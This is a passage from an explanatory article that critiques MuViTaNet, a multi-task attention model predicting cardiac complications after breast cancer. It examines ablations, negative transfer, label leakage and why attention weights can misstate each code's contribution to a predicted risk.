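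Multi-task training also reduced differences in false positive rates between age groups, without any fairness penalty. Pham and colleagues chose a cut-off for each predicted risk and counted women above it who did not develop the complication as false positives. They then measured how far the rate in each of three age groups was from the overall rate. The average gap fell for all six complications, for example from 0.136 to 0.094 for atrial fibrillation and from 0.205 to 0.177 for stroke. Better ranking may explain part of this drop, since a model with fewer false positives has less room for large gaps. The stroke gap is still large, at almost 18 percentage points.

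### What the ablation isolates

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a model and measure how much worse it performs. When Pham and colleagues removed MuViTaNet's task-specific attention and decoders, the average AUROC fell from 0.8102 to 0.7385, with neither version using the unlabelled patients. The reduced version was a set of single-task models, each trained on one complication, so the amount of data used to train the encoder changed along with the attention and the decoders. The comparison therefore can't show which of these changes caused the drop.

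Comparing the other multi-task models doesn't resolve this, because Pham and colleagues gave every multi-task model in the experiment complication-specific attention and decoders.

Dipole is roughly a bidirectional GRU with attention over visits, and it had almost the same AUROC as a bidirectional GRU when both were trained separately for each complication. Multi-task training raised both AUROCs by about 0.05. MuViTaNet's architecture, trained separately for each complication, did no better than a random forest on code counts. These results suggest indirectly that most of the gain came from sharing, but they don't test whether each complication needs its own weights.

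A direct test would be to replace MuViTaNet's six pairs of scoring networks with one pair shared by all complications, while keeping its encoders, six decoders and training schedule the same. The averages over codes and visits would then be the same for stroke as for heart failure, and only the decoders could treat the two differently. If the AUROC stayed near 0.816, separate attention weights would not be improving the ranking. That result is quite possible, because the decoders are nonlinear and also receive **h**\* directly.

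Another run could replace attention with plain averages to test whether attention is necessary. Each version would need several random starts, because chance in training can produce small differences. The gain from the unlabelled patients, for example, was about half the standard deviation of 0.012 reported for the full model's average.

### How the choice of patients affects the gain

The negative patients had no cardiac complications, so the stroke dataset, for instance, contains no women who developed only heart failure. Each task is therefore partly to predict whether a patient develops any cardiac complication.

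A model that estimates only a woman's general cardiac risk could do well on all six datasets without distinguishing between the complications. The atrial fibrillation dataset has just 322 positive cases for learning this general risk, while the six datasets together have 9,934 (counting a woman once for each complication she developed). Sharing could therefore greatly improve prediction of atrial fibrillation even if the model learned nothing specific to it.

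In a clinic, the model would also have to estimate atrial fibrillation risk for women who will develop only hypertension, so its AUROC could be lower than in Pham and colleagues' test. A simple check is to rank the women in the atrial fibrillation dataset by their predicted risk of hypertension. If that gave an AUROC close to 0.81, the atrial fibrillation output would add little beyond the hypertension output. A better test would include women with other complications among the negatives.

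The same woman can also appear in several datasets. If Pham and colleagues split each dataset independently, she could be in the training set for heart failure and the test set for stroke. The shared encoder would then be tested on a record it had already trained on. If she had no complications, her heart-failure label would also reveal her stroke label, because negatives have none of the six complications. Separate models can't benefit from this leak, so it would inflate the apparent gain from sharing.

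Neither MuViTaNet paper states whether each woman was in the same part of the data for every task. The code repository's front page lists one fold number per run, which doesn't answer the question, and the repository omits the claims data for copyright reasons. Developers can avoid the problem by assigning each patient to a part once, before building the separate datasets.

Logistic regression, the simplest comparison model, was also weak. It reached an AUROC of only 0.57 for peripheral arterial disease. Ranking women by their three age groups alone gives 0.62, calculated from the patient numbers that Pham and colleagues report by age. The regression used code counts without age, whereas MuViTaNet receives the age group. A carefully tuned regression with the same information would be a fairer comparison.

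### When sharing makes predictions worse

Negative transfer occurs when training on one task makes a model worse at another. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists several causes that apply equally to clinical models. Tasks may need different representations, a task with far more data may dominate training, or the tasks may push the shared parameters in conflicting directions.

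When two complications require conflicting changes to shared parameters, training on both can increase the error on one of them. Suppose an encoder has two shared parameters. Training on hypertension would change them by (4, 1), and training on stroke would change them by (−1, 1), so the combined change is (3, 2). The dot product of the combined change and the stroke change is 3 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −1, which is negative, so the combined step increases the error on stroke. MuViTaNet alternates between complications, but the changes accumulate in the same way, and most of the labelled batches are for hypertension.

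Clinical outcomes are prone to such conflicts. *A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (2026), which describes a severity score based on diagnosis codes, warns that one outcome can dominate multi-task training because outcomes differ in frequency, noise and their relation to severity. Sharing also did some harm in the studies by Ding and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues.

How often sharing harms prediction depends on the field. *On the Potential of Multi-Task Learning in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) compares multi-task models with separate models for forecasting the next steps and timing of business processes. It covers 1,404 multi-task models for each of three network designs, with different datasets, task combinations, training methods and random starts. For every design, at least three-quarters of the multi-task models did better than separate models, but some did worse. *Characterization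 of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) reports that results are still mixed and negative transfer persists in predicting which drugs act on which proteins, long considered an ideal use of multi-task learning.

### Nine complications after surgery

A large hospital study found much less benefit than the MuViTaNet experiment. Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic predictions of postoperative complications*, studied 56,242 patients who had 67,481 operations at a university medical center. They trained nine separate neural networks and one multi-task network on operations up to November 2018, and tested them on later operations in other patients. They explained the predictions with integrated gradients instead of attention weights. With all the data from before and during surgery, the AUROCs were:

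| Outcome | Share of test operations | Separate models | Multi-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.6% | 0.903 | 0.918 |
| Venous thromboembolism (blood clots) | 5.4% | 0.821 | 0.827 |
| Prolonged mechanical ventilation | 7.8% | 0.925 | 0.931 |
| Sepsis | 8.7% | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| Cardiovascular complications | 16.3% | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Acute kidney injury | 16.9% | 0.826 | 0.824 |
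| Neurological complications | 20.2% | 0.855 | 0.852 |
| Wound complications | 21.4% | 0.777 | 0.774 |
| Prolonged intensive care | 33.3% | 0.919 | 0.914 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the average gain was only 0.002. Still, the multi-task model did slightly better on the five rarest outcomes and slightly worse on the four most common ones, which matches Ding and colleagues' finding. When the networks received only measurements taken during surgery, sharing significantly raised the AUROC for two outcomes, from 0.78 to 0.80 for sepsis and from 0.71 to 0.74 for blood clots. When they received only data from before surgery, sharing made no significant difference.

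The clearest advantage was that one network takes less computation to train than nine. But when Shickel and colleagues ran each network 100 times with some of its units randomly switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, the multi-task predictions using all the data varied more for all nine outcomes. For death in hospital, the variance was almost twice as high. A developer who wants to show clinicians how uncertain a prediction is would have to account for this higher variance.

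*Interpretable Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications* (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, was more favourable to sharing. In data from 43,943 patients, sharing significantly improved AUROC for six outcomes when the models used only measurements from surgery. For prolonged ventilation, the AUROC was 0.92 with sharing and 0.88 without, whereas in the 2023 results both were about 0.92. The separate networks did better in the later study, while the multi-task network did about the same or slightly worse. A gain from sharing can therefore depend on how well the separate models perform.

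MuViTaNet may have gained so much more for two reasons. Even the rarest outcome in the surgical study, death in hospital, had 788 cases in the development data, compared with about 230 training cases of atrial fibrillation in each round of Pham and colleagues' cross-validation. The surgical models also had to distinguish patients with one complication from patients with others, so a general estimate of illness severity would not have been enough. Nobody has yet trained MuViTaNet with more realistic negatives to separate these explanations.

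### Complication models from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies report gains from multi-task models, but many of their comparisons also change something else. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CT-integrated pathophysiology-guided, clinically causal cognition-led interpretable lesion context characterization and risk reasoning*, predicted three complications of microwave ablation, a treatment that destroys lung tumours with heat. Their model uses attention over regions of a CT scan. The table shows its AUROC with and without attention, next to that of separate models:

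| Complication | Separate models, no attention | Multi-task, no attention | Multi-task with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.903 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.835 | 0.823 | 0.871 |
| Pleural reaction | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.847 |

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement over separate models to joint learning. However, the multi-task model without attention did slightly worse than the separate models, so attention could account for the whole gain. The test set is also too small to establish either effect. It had 56 patients, about 16 of whom would have had a pneumothorax, so an AUROC of 0.90 is uncertain by roughly 0.10 in each direction.

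*A novel generative multi-task representation learning approach for predicting postoperative complications* (2025) describes surgVAE, a model for six complications of cardiac surgery. It learned from 89,246 operations, of which only 6,502 were in the cardiac surgery group. Its average AUROC was 0.831 and its average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.409, 3.7% and 3.4% higher than the best alternative method's. Learning from other kinds of surgery is a promising way to deal with scarce cases, but it also means the gain can't be credited to sharing between complications alone.

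*Bayesian machine learning enables discovery of risk factors for hepatosplenic multimorbidity*, which studies liver and spleen conditions related to the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, provides more direct evidence for sharing. Its comparison included single-task and multi-task neural networks, and the multi-task models had markedly higher AUROCs. Their area under the precision–recall curve was only marginally higher, and it was low for all models because the conditions were rare.

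Some models that predict many outcomes share nothing between them. Coelho, Paupério and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Output Machine Learning for Prediction of Postoperative Outcomes After Cardiac Surgery*, predicted 13 outcomes but fitted a separate regression model for each. Of 1,414 patients, they analysed the 513 with complete data, and two of the outcomes occurred in only one patient each. "Multi-output" here means that the study predicted several outcomes. Because the models were separate, the results provide no evidence about shared representations.

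### Comparisons to ask for

Anyone reviewing a model with complication-specific attention should ask for:

- the same encoder and attention trained separately for each complication, with equally careful tuning
- a multi-task version with one common set of attention weights and separate decoders, and another with plain averages
- a random forest and a well-tuned regression with the same inputs, including age
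- results for each complication, with the number of cases, the area under the precision–recall curve and confidence intervals
- a test in which the negatives include patients who developed other complications
- confirmation that no test patient for one complication was a training patient for another, and preferably a test on later patients or at another hospital

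## How to read the weights for a complication and for a patient

For each complication, Pham and colleagues rank the codes that had the largest MuViTaNet attention weights among the women who developed it. They also give the weights for individual patients in two case studies. Most of the listed codes look medically sensible, but the six lists are very similar, and one contains a code that the study's rules should have excluded. In one of the case studies, the code with the largest weight affected the estimated risk much less than the code ranked below it.

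### From weights to a ranked list

To make the lists, Pham and colleagues take the weights over codes and multiply each one by the number of codes in the record, because a long record spreads its total weight over more codes. In a record of 20 codes, the average weight is 0.05, which becomes 1 after rescaling. A rescaled weight of 3 therefore means three times the average attention for that record.

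Rescaling hides how much of the weighted average each code supplied. A weight of 0.30 in a record of 10 codes becomes 3, while a weight of 0.05 in a record of 100 codes becomes 5. The second code ranks higher, although it supplied only 5% of its patient's average. Long records can also have more influence on the list, since a rescaled weight can reach 100 in a record of 100 codes but only 10 in a record of 10.

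The next step is to average the rescaled weights over all the women who developed the complication. Pham and colleagues don't explain how they treat women who never had a given code, and this choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women have code X, with an average rescaled weight of 4, and 20 have code Y, with an average of 10. If women without a code count as zero, X scores 0.8 and Y scores 0.2. If the average covers only women with the code, X scores 4 and Y scores 10. Counting zeros favours common codes, while leaving those women out can put a code near the top because of a few patients. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes a similar bias in explanations of text classifiers, towards frequent words that have little impact.

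The average also excludes the women who did not develop the complication. If a code has the same average weight among them, its high rank is not specific to the women at risk. A second list for the women without the complication would show whether this is so.

Because attention weights are never negative, their average can't show that a code raised the estimated risk for some patients and lowered it for others. With signed contributions, the result depends on whether the signs are dropped before or after averaging. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both orders. If two patients have contributions of +0.6 and −0.6, averaging first gives 0, while dropping the signs first gives 0.6. Averaging attention weights is like dropping the signs first, except that attention weights have no signs to drop.

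Mixed effects occur in clinical models. In *OmniTFT*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) forecast vital signs and laboratory results in intensive care, and estimated both attention and signed contributions. Creatine kinase, an enzyme measured in blood, was important for several forecasts. It lowered the heart-rate forecast for many patients and raised it for others.

Finally, Pham and colleagues list only the ten highest-ranked codes, without their scores, so readers can't tell whether the tenth code was far ahead of the eleventh or almost level with it. Readers also can't tell how much the lists would change if the model were trained again. Cross-validation produced five versions of MuViTaNet, and neither paper specifies whether the lists come from one version or all five.

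Retraining can change the weights considerably. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers ten times with the same data and settings but different random starts. Their datasets included two sets of clinical notes, for diabetes and anaemia. Accuracy typically varied by one or two percentage points, yet on average 40–60% of the most important items differed between runs. Averages over hundreds of patients should be more stable than weights for a single text, but a developer needs to check this. In cross-validation of OmniTFT, the standard deviation of a feature's attention was typically about 31% of its mean, and for more than a quarter of the features it was at least half the mean.

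### What the six lists contain

The table combines the published lists. Each number is the code's rank for that complication, and a dash means the code is not in the top ten.

| Code | Atrial fibrillation | Coronary artery disease | Heart failure | Hypertension | Peripheral arterial disease | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other cardiac arrhythmias (I49) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitral valve disorders (I34) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
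| Varicose veins of the legs (I83) | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Other disorders of veins (I87) | 10 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Diseases of capillaries (I78) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | – |
| Embolism and thrombosis (I82) | 6 | 7 | 5 | – | 8 | 5 |
| Type 2 diabetes (E11) | – | 5 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Other peripheral vascular diseases (I73) | – | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Ill-defined heart disease (I51) | 3 | – | 7 | – | – | 10 |
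| Obesity (E66) | – | – | 10 | 6 | – | – |
| Low blood pressure (I95) | – | 8 | – | – | – | 8 |
| Pain in throat and chest (R07) | – | – | – | 10 | – | 9 |
| Paroxysmal tachycardia (I47) | 4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Other conduction disorders (I45) | 7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Aortic valve disorders (I35) | 9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Angina (I20) | – | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| Abnormal blood-pressure reading (R03) | – | – | – | 2 | – | – |
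| Nonspecific lymphadenitis (I88) | – | – | – | – | 6 | – |
| Other disorders of lymphatic vessels (I89) | – | – | – | – | 9 | – |

The six lists of ten codes contain only 19 different codes. Four of them (I34, I49, I83 and I87) are in all six lists and another four are in five, so eight codes fill 44 of the 60 places. Heart failure shares eight of its ten codes with each of coronary artery disease, hypertension, peripheral arterial disease and stroke. Even atrial fibrillation, which has the most distinctive list, shares at least five codes with every other complication.

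A difference of two codes in ten is small compared with the differences Madhyastha and Jain found between runs of the same model, so it is weak evidence that MuViTaNet learned different patterns for heart failure and coronary artery disease.

All 19 codes are diagnoses, although the model also receives procedures and medications. Fifteen of them come from the ICD chapter on diseases of the circulatory system, and these fill 50 of the 60 places.

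### Shared risk factors or general cardiac risk

Pham and colleagues consider the overlap reasonable because all six complications are cardiovascular diseases. They add that several of the codes have known clinical links to the complications. For example, people with type 2 diabetes are two to four times more likely to develop heart disease, and obesity is a risk factor for heart failure and hypertension.

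Agdamag, Manaila-Nabi and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this interpretation in their review, *Risk Prediction for Heart Failure in Patients with Cancer*. They name high blood lipids, hypertension, diabetes, obesity and smoking as risk factors for both cancer and cardiovascular disease. Diabetes is in five of MuViTaNet's six lists and obesity is in two. Hypertension can't be in any of them, because women who already had it were not eligible. But high blood lipids and smoking are also missing, while varicose veins, which aren't named as a risk factor in the review, are in all six. The model may still have used information about lipids, for instance through codes for lipid-lowering drugs that fell outside the top ten.

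The other possible explanation is that the weights mostly reflect general cardiac risk. Given how Pham and colleagues chose the negative patients, a scoring network could do well by giving large weights to any sign of heart or blood vessel disease. That would explain why arrhythmias and vein disorders rank highly in almost every list. The averaging may add to the overlap, because a woman who developed both heart failure and hypertension counts towards both lists.

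Both explanations could be partly right, but they support different claims to a clinician. Diabetes can be a legitimate reason to expect either heart failure or stroke. If the weights mark general risk, however, a list headed "reasons for heart failure" overstates how much the model has learned about heart failure in particular.

A developer could investigate this by computing all six sets of weights for the same group of women, so that any differences must come from the scoring networks. The developer could also give the heart-failure decoder the averages computed with the stroke weights. If its estimates hardly changed, the separate weights would add little that is specific to heart failure. Neither check requires retraining.

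The codes that appear in only one list are the best evidence that the weights are specific to each complication. Paroxysmal tachycardia and conduction disorders are disturbances of heart rhythm, so they fit atrial fibrillation well. An abnormal blood-pressure reading fits hypertension. The two lymphatic codes are harder to connect with narrowed arteries in the legs. They may come from investigations of swollen lymph nodes shortly before the cancer diagnosis, though the papers provide no evidence either way.

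Some codes may also be early records of the complication itself. R03 records a high blood pressure reading in someone without a diagnosis of hypertension, so a doctor may already have suspected hypertension. I73 includes "peripheral vascular disease, unspecified". In *Model-Based Algorithms for Detecting Peripheral Artery Disease Using Administrative Data*, nearly half of the study population had that code or its ICD-9 equivalent. Pham and colleagues define peripheral arterial disease by I70 alone, so a woman with I73 in her record may already have had the disease the model was supposed to predict.

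The lists also omit cancer treatment, an important cause of heart failure in these patients. Agdamag and colleagues describe several treatments, including anthracyclines (a group of chemotherapy drugs) and chest radiation, as an established cause of heart damage. MuViTaNet's input ends at the cancer diagnosis, before most treatment begins. A clinician who read the heart-failure list as a summary of why breast cancer survivors develop heart failure would miss this cause.

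### Angina in the coronary list

Angina (I20), chest pain caused by reduced blood flow to the heart, ranks tenth for coronary artery disease. Pham and colleagues list it among the codes that make clinical sense, since angina is a symptom of the disease. But they define coronary artery disease as codes I20 to I25, so angina itself counts as the outcome. The study excluded women with earlier cardiac complications, and the input ended at the cancer diagnosis, so no woman in the coronary dataset should have had I20 in her input.

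The papers don't mention the conflict. A change of coding systems may have caused it. The claims run from 2012 to 2017, and the United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. Pham and colleagues converted the older diagnosis codes. If they applied the exclusion rule before the conversion, the rule could have missed a 2014 angina diagnosis coded as 413 in ICD-9, which then became I20.

The dates could also be the problem. If the input included the visit when a woman received her cancer diagnosis, and the six-month prediction window opened the same day, an angina code from that visit could have been both an input and an outcome.

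A third possibility is that the program ignored isolated codes and excluded only women with repeated or confirmed diagnoses. Isolated codes can be unreliable because, as *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns, a coded diagnosis may be one that doctors considered before settling on another. *Coding rules for uncertain and “ruled out” diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11* reports that US guidelines generally discourage coding conditions that doctors have ruled out, so this should be less common in American data. Alternatively, the published definition of the outcome may contain an error.

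Pham and colleagues removed codes found in fewer than 200 patients, and I20 (angina) remained. If they counted only codes in the model's input, at least 200 women had angina in their records before the cancer diagnosis, too many to be a few stray errors. If they counted codes from the whole period, we can't tell from the filter how often I20 appeared in the input.

Label leakage occurs when a model's input contains information about the outcome that would not be available in practice. It can make a model look far more accurate than it is. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. Their logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.976, but its strongest predictors included cardiac arrest and brain death. Staff finalise such codes after discharge, when a prediction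 is no longer useful. Of 92 published studies that predicted outcomes within the same admission, 37 used diagnosis codes as inputs.

MuViTaNet predicts complications over the following six months, so it is less exposed to this problem. But if angina codes leaked into the input, the AUROC of 0.807 for coronary artery disease is probably too high. The attention weight on angina might then accurately show what the model used but still be useless as an early warning.

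Developers can find such errors by comparing each ranked list with the codes that define the outcome. Xu and colleagues also masked inputs that would reveal the answer. For example, their model can't use the previous 24 hours' creatinine to forecast creatinine, so that feature's attention is zero. The equivalent for MuViTaNet would be to remove I20 to I25 from the coronary inputs, retrain the model, and compare the new AUROC and ranked list with the originals. This requires access to the claims data.

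Masking would not remove codes such as R03 and I73, which can indicate a suspected complication without being part of its definition. A gap between the last input and the prediction window can help. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure* (Volpi e Silva, Nogueira-Pileggi and colleagues, 2026) discarded everything from the 12 months before a patient's first heart-failure code. In its Brazilian outpatient data, doctors must enter a diagnosis to get most procedures authorised, so a code often means only a suspicion. A 12-month gap would leave some women in the MuViTaNet study with no record, since the study required only six months, but a gap of one or two months might be practical.

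### A high estimated risk of heart failure

The case studies show what a clinician would see for a single patient. The first is a woman who developed heart failure, and the second is a woman from the hypertension dataset who did not develop hypertension. These are the five codes with the largest weights for each of them:

| Rank | Heart-failure case | Weight | Hypertension case | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
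| 1 | High blood-pressure reading | 0.26 | Metformin | 0.56 |
| 2 | Type 2 diabetes | 0.25 | Type 2 diabetes | 0.22 |
| 3 | Obesity | 0.12 | Annual gynaecological examination | 0.13 |
| 4 | Open wound of the hand | 0.05 | Fentanyl injection | 0.02 |
| 5 | Breast biopsy | 0.04 | Urine albumin test | 0.02 |

For the first woman, MuViTaNet estimated a heart-failure risk of 0.7790. Her three highest-weighted codes together have 0.63 of the total weight, and a cardiologist would recognise all of them as relevant. The fourth, a hand wound, has no obvious connection with heart failure. A screen that showed only the ranking would list it among her five most important codes. Showing its weight of 0.05 would at least make clear how far it is behind the first three.

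The weights over her visits are much more even. The five largest are 0.11, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09. Interpreting them requires the number of visits, which the papers don't give. The list includes a visit 11, so she had at least 11. With exactly 11 visits, equal weights would be 0.091, so the model would have weighted her visits almost equally. With 33 visits, about the average in the study, equal weights would be 0.030, and each of the five would have had roughly three times that or more. Either way, the five weights are too close to single out one visit as the most important.

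Pham and colleagues then removed items from the record and ran the model again. Removing visits 3 and 9 lowered the estimated risk from 0.7790 to 0.5284, and removing the codes for diabetes, obesity and the blood-pressure reading lowered it to 0.4834. This is better evidence than the weights alone because it shows that the estimate depended on the removed items.

Pham and colleagues removed the three codes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and one code might account for most of the fall. The two removals also overlap, because visits 3 and 9 contained the diabetes and obesity codes. The estimate of 0.4834 is still nearly twice the share of positive patients in the dataset, so something else in the record must have kept it high.

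Pham and colleagues also ran no control. To learn whether the weights had identified the right codes, they would have needed to remove three other codes, preferably many sets chosen at random, and compare the changes. If random removals also lowered the estimate to about 0.5, the fall would show only that the model was sensitive to missing codes.

### Metformin and the direction of an effect

Pham and colleagues removed metformin and diabetes separately for the second woman, which makes her case more informative. Changes in probability are hard to compare when the risk is near 0 or 1, so the table also gives the change in log-odds, log(risk / (1 − risk)). The decoder computes the log-odds before applying the function σ.

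| Record | Attention weight of removed code | Estimated risk of hypertension | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 0.2330 | – |
| Without metformin | 0.56 | 0.3380 | +0.52 |
| Without diabetes | 0.22 | 0.0373 | −2.06 |

Removing metformin from the record raised the estimate, and removing diabetes lowered it sharply. Diabetes had less than half the weight of metformin, but removing it changed the log-odds about four times as much. The weights also could not have shown that the two effects went in opposite directions. A clinician who saw only the weights would probably take metformin as the main reason for the woman's estimated risk, even though including it lowered the estimate.

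Pham and colleagues conclude that MuViTaNet takes account of both the disease and its treatment. That is reasonable, but the estimate's rise without metformin could have another cause. If the program excludes absent codes from the softmax, removing metformin spreads its weight of 0.56 over the other codes. The weight on diabetes would then rise from 0.22 to 0.22 / 0.44 = 0.50. The estimate might have risen because the diabetes vector made up more of the average, even if the metformin vector did not itself lower it.

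The result also doesn't show that metformin protects patients from hypertension. *Genetically Proxied Therapeutic Effect of Metformin Use, Blood Pressure, and Hypertension’s Risk* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cites two meta-analyses of randomised trials that disagree. One found that metformin lowered systolic blood pressure across 26 trials, and the other found no significant effect across 41. The paper's own study used genetic variants as a substitute for taking the drug and suggested that metformin reduces the risk of hypertension, but the combined result was significant under only one of its two statistical models. MuViTaNet could also have learned the association from differences between diabetic women who take metformin and those who don't.

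Pham and colleagues chose both patients as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often a code with a smaller weight has a larger effect on the prediction. Measuring that would require systematic removal tests on many patients, with random removals for comparison. But the metformin case does show that the code with the larger weight doesn't always have the larger effect.

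## Why a weight can differ from a contribution

The metformin result follows from how models turn attention weights into a risk estimate. An item's contribution is the amount by which it raises or lowers the model's output. This depends on the item's attention weight, its vector, and what the decoder does with that vector. A screen that lists only weights doesn't show the vector or the decoder's effect on it.

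### Weights have no sign

The simplest case is a linear decoder, which multiplies the average vector **a** by fixed coefficients **w** and adds a constant *b* to get the log-odds. Because **a** is a sum of weighted code vectors, the log-odds split into one term per code:

log-odds = **w** · **a** + *b* = β₁*r*₁ + β₂*r*₂ + … + *b*, where *r*ᵢ = **w** · **u**ᵢ

Each code's contribution is thus its attention weight βᵢ multiplied by *r*ᵢ, the code's value to the decoder. Suppose the decoder for complication A in the invented example has the coefficients (−1, 3) and no constant. The contributions, calculated from unrounded weights, are:

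| Code | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 0.665 | −1 | −0.665 |
| Diabetes | 0.245 | 3 | +0.734 |
| Obesity | 0.090 | 1 | +0.090 |

The contributions add up to 0.159, which gives an estimated risk of 0.54. Metformin has by far the largest weight, but it lowers the estimate. Diabetes has just over a third of metformin's weight, but it raises the estimate by slightly more than metformin lowers it.

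With the original example's decoder coefficients, (1, 2), the contributions would be 0.665, 0.489 and 0.135, all positive and in the same order as the weights. The attention weights are the same for both decoders, so a clinician can't tell from them whether metformin counted for or against the complication.

MuViTaNet's two-layer decoder is nonlinear, so its output doesn't split exactly into one term per code, and the effect of one code can depend on the others. Even when each complication has its own weights, they don't show whether a code raised or lowered the estimated risk, so a code with a large weight for stroke may have lowered the estimated risk of stroke.

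Pathology models often use the same kind of weighted average, over small patches of a tissue slide. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, examined a head and neck tumour that a model had wrongly classified as free of human papillomavirus (HPV). They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network and gives each patch a signed score. The scores showed evidence for HPV at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour, which explained the error. The attention map could not distinguish evidence for HPV from evidence against it. Jin and colleagues note that saliency maps, which use the absolute value of the gradient, also hide whether evidence is positive or negative.

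The length of a vector also matters. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, analysed BERT, a language model whose input includes a marker between passages. The marker got very large attention weights, but its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors, but not smaller weights. In a model of patient records, a routine check-up could likewise have a large weight and almost no effect.

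The length of a code's vector alone isn't a reliable guide to its contribution either. With the coefficients (−1, 3), a code with the vector (3, 1) would contribute nothing at any weight, because −3 + 3 = 0, even though its vector is longer than the other three.

### Different weights can give the same prediction

If two codes have the same vector **u**, their part of the average is β₁**u** + β₂**u** = (β₁ + β₂)**u**, so only the total of their weights affects the prediction. Weights of 0.5 and 0.1 give the same prediction as 0.1 and 0.5, but a clinician would interpret the two lists differently. MuViTaNet's scoring network would give both codes the same weight if their vectors were identical, but it can give them different weights if the vectors differ even slightly.

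The vectors don't have to be alike for this to happen. In the example, the obesity vector (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between those of metformin (1, 0) and diabetes (0, 1). Weight can therefore move from obesity to the other two in equal parts, or back again, without changing the average:

| Metformin | Diabetes | Obesity | Average vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.710 | 0.290 | 0 | (0.710, 0.290) |
| 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | (0.710, 0.290) |
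| 0.421 | 0 | 0.579 | (0.710, 0.290) |

(A softmax can get arbitrarily close to the zeros but not reach them.) The decoder receives the same vector in all three cases, so any decoder, linear or not, estimates the same risk for each. Yet obesity looks irrelevant in the first row and like the most important code in the last. Its contribution under the coefficients (−1, 3) also changes, from 0 to 0.579, so multiplying weights by values doesn't remove the ambiguity.

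According to *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), the number of independent ways to change the weights without changing the average is the number of items minus the number of linearly independent vectors among them. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 can remove one of these ways. A transformer can therefore have infinitely many sets of weights for the same output when the input has more items than each attention vector has numbers, as *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out. MuViTaNet's visit vectors may be long enough to avoid this, since the average record has only about 33 visits.

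However, the clinician sees a single risk and not the whole average vector. Under a linear decoder, changes δᵢ to the weights leave the risk the same if they satisfy just two equations:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ = 0

δ₁*r*₁ + δ₂*r*₂ + … + δₙ*r*ₙ = 0

For a record with 20 codes, that gives two equations in 20 unknowns, which leaves at least 18 independent ways to change the weights. A trained scoring network is more constrained because it has to work for every patient. The argument therefore proves that other weights exist for a given patient, but not that training would produce them.

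One possible remedy is to subtract the part of the weights that can't affect the output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) calls the remainder effective attention, and this subtraction removes most of BERT's weight on the marker between passages. But the remaining numbers no longer form a probability distribution, so a screen couldn't present them as shares.

The evidence can also be redundant. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, searched breast tissue slides for small groups of patches that were enough on their own to preserve a model's prediction. With groups of eight patches, 73% of the slides had at least two such groups that shared no patches. Random groups almost never preserved the prediction. Ranking patches by attention merges these separate groups into one list. A diabetes code and a metformin prescription may be similarly interchangeable in a patient's record.

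### A visit's vector contains other visits

Before MuViTaNet computes weights over visits, its bidirectional GRU has already passed information between them. A simpler encoder shows the consequence. Suppose each visit has one number, and the encoder summarizes the visit by adding half of the previous visit's summary to that number. The first visit contains a heart diagnosis and has the number 8, while the two later visits have 0. The summaries are then 8, 4 and 2. If all the attention falls on the third visit, the decoder receives 2, all of which comes from the first visit, so a clinician who looked up the third visit would find nothing relevant.

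In the heart-failure case, the weight of 0.11 on visit 9 therefore applies to a summary of visit 9 and the visits around it, and doesn't measure how much the events of that day mattered.

Attention may still pick out the most informative summaries. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) estimated how much information the vectors at each attention rank contained about the model's output. It tested several designs on text, including clinical notes about diabetes and anaemia. In the design that combined a bidirectional recurrent encoder with the kind of scoring network MuViTaNet uses, the ranking by weight closely matched the ranking by information, with an average rank correlation of 0.92.

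This is the best evidence in favour of weights like MuViTaNet's, but it has two limits. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis connects the output to the encoder's vectors, not to the original input. They also found that the order became unreliable when the weights were close together, as the largest visit weights were in the heart-failure case.

Mixing context can also make the weights less convincing to people. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) compared attention with the words that human annotators had marked as relevant, and concluded that deeper mixing made attention less plausible.

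### Information that bypasses the weights

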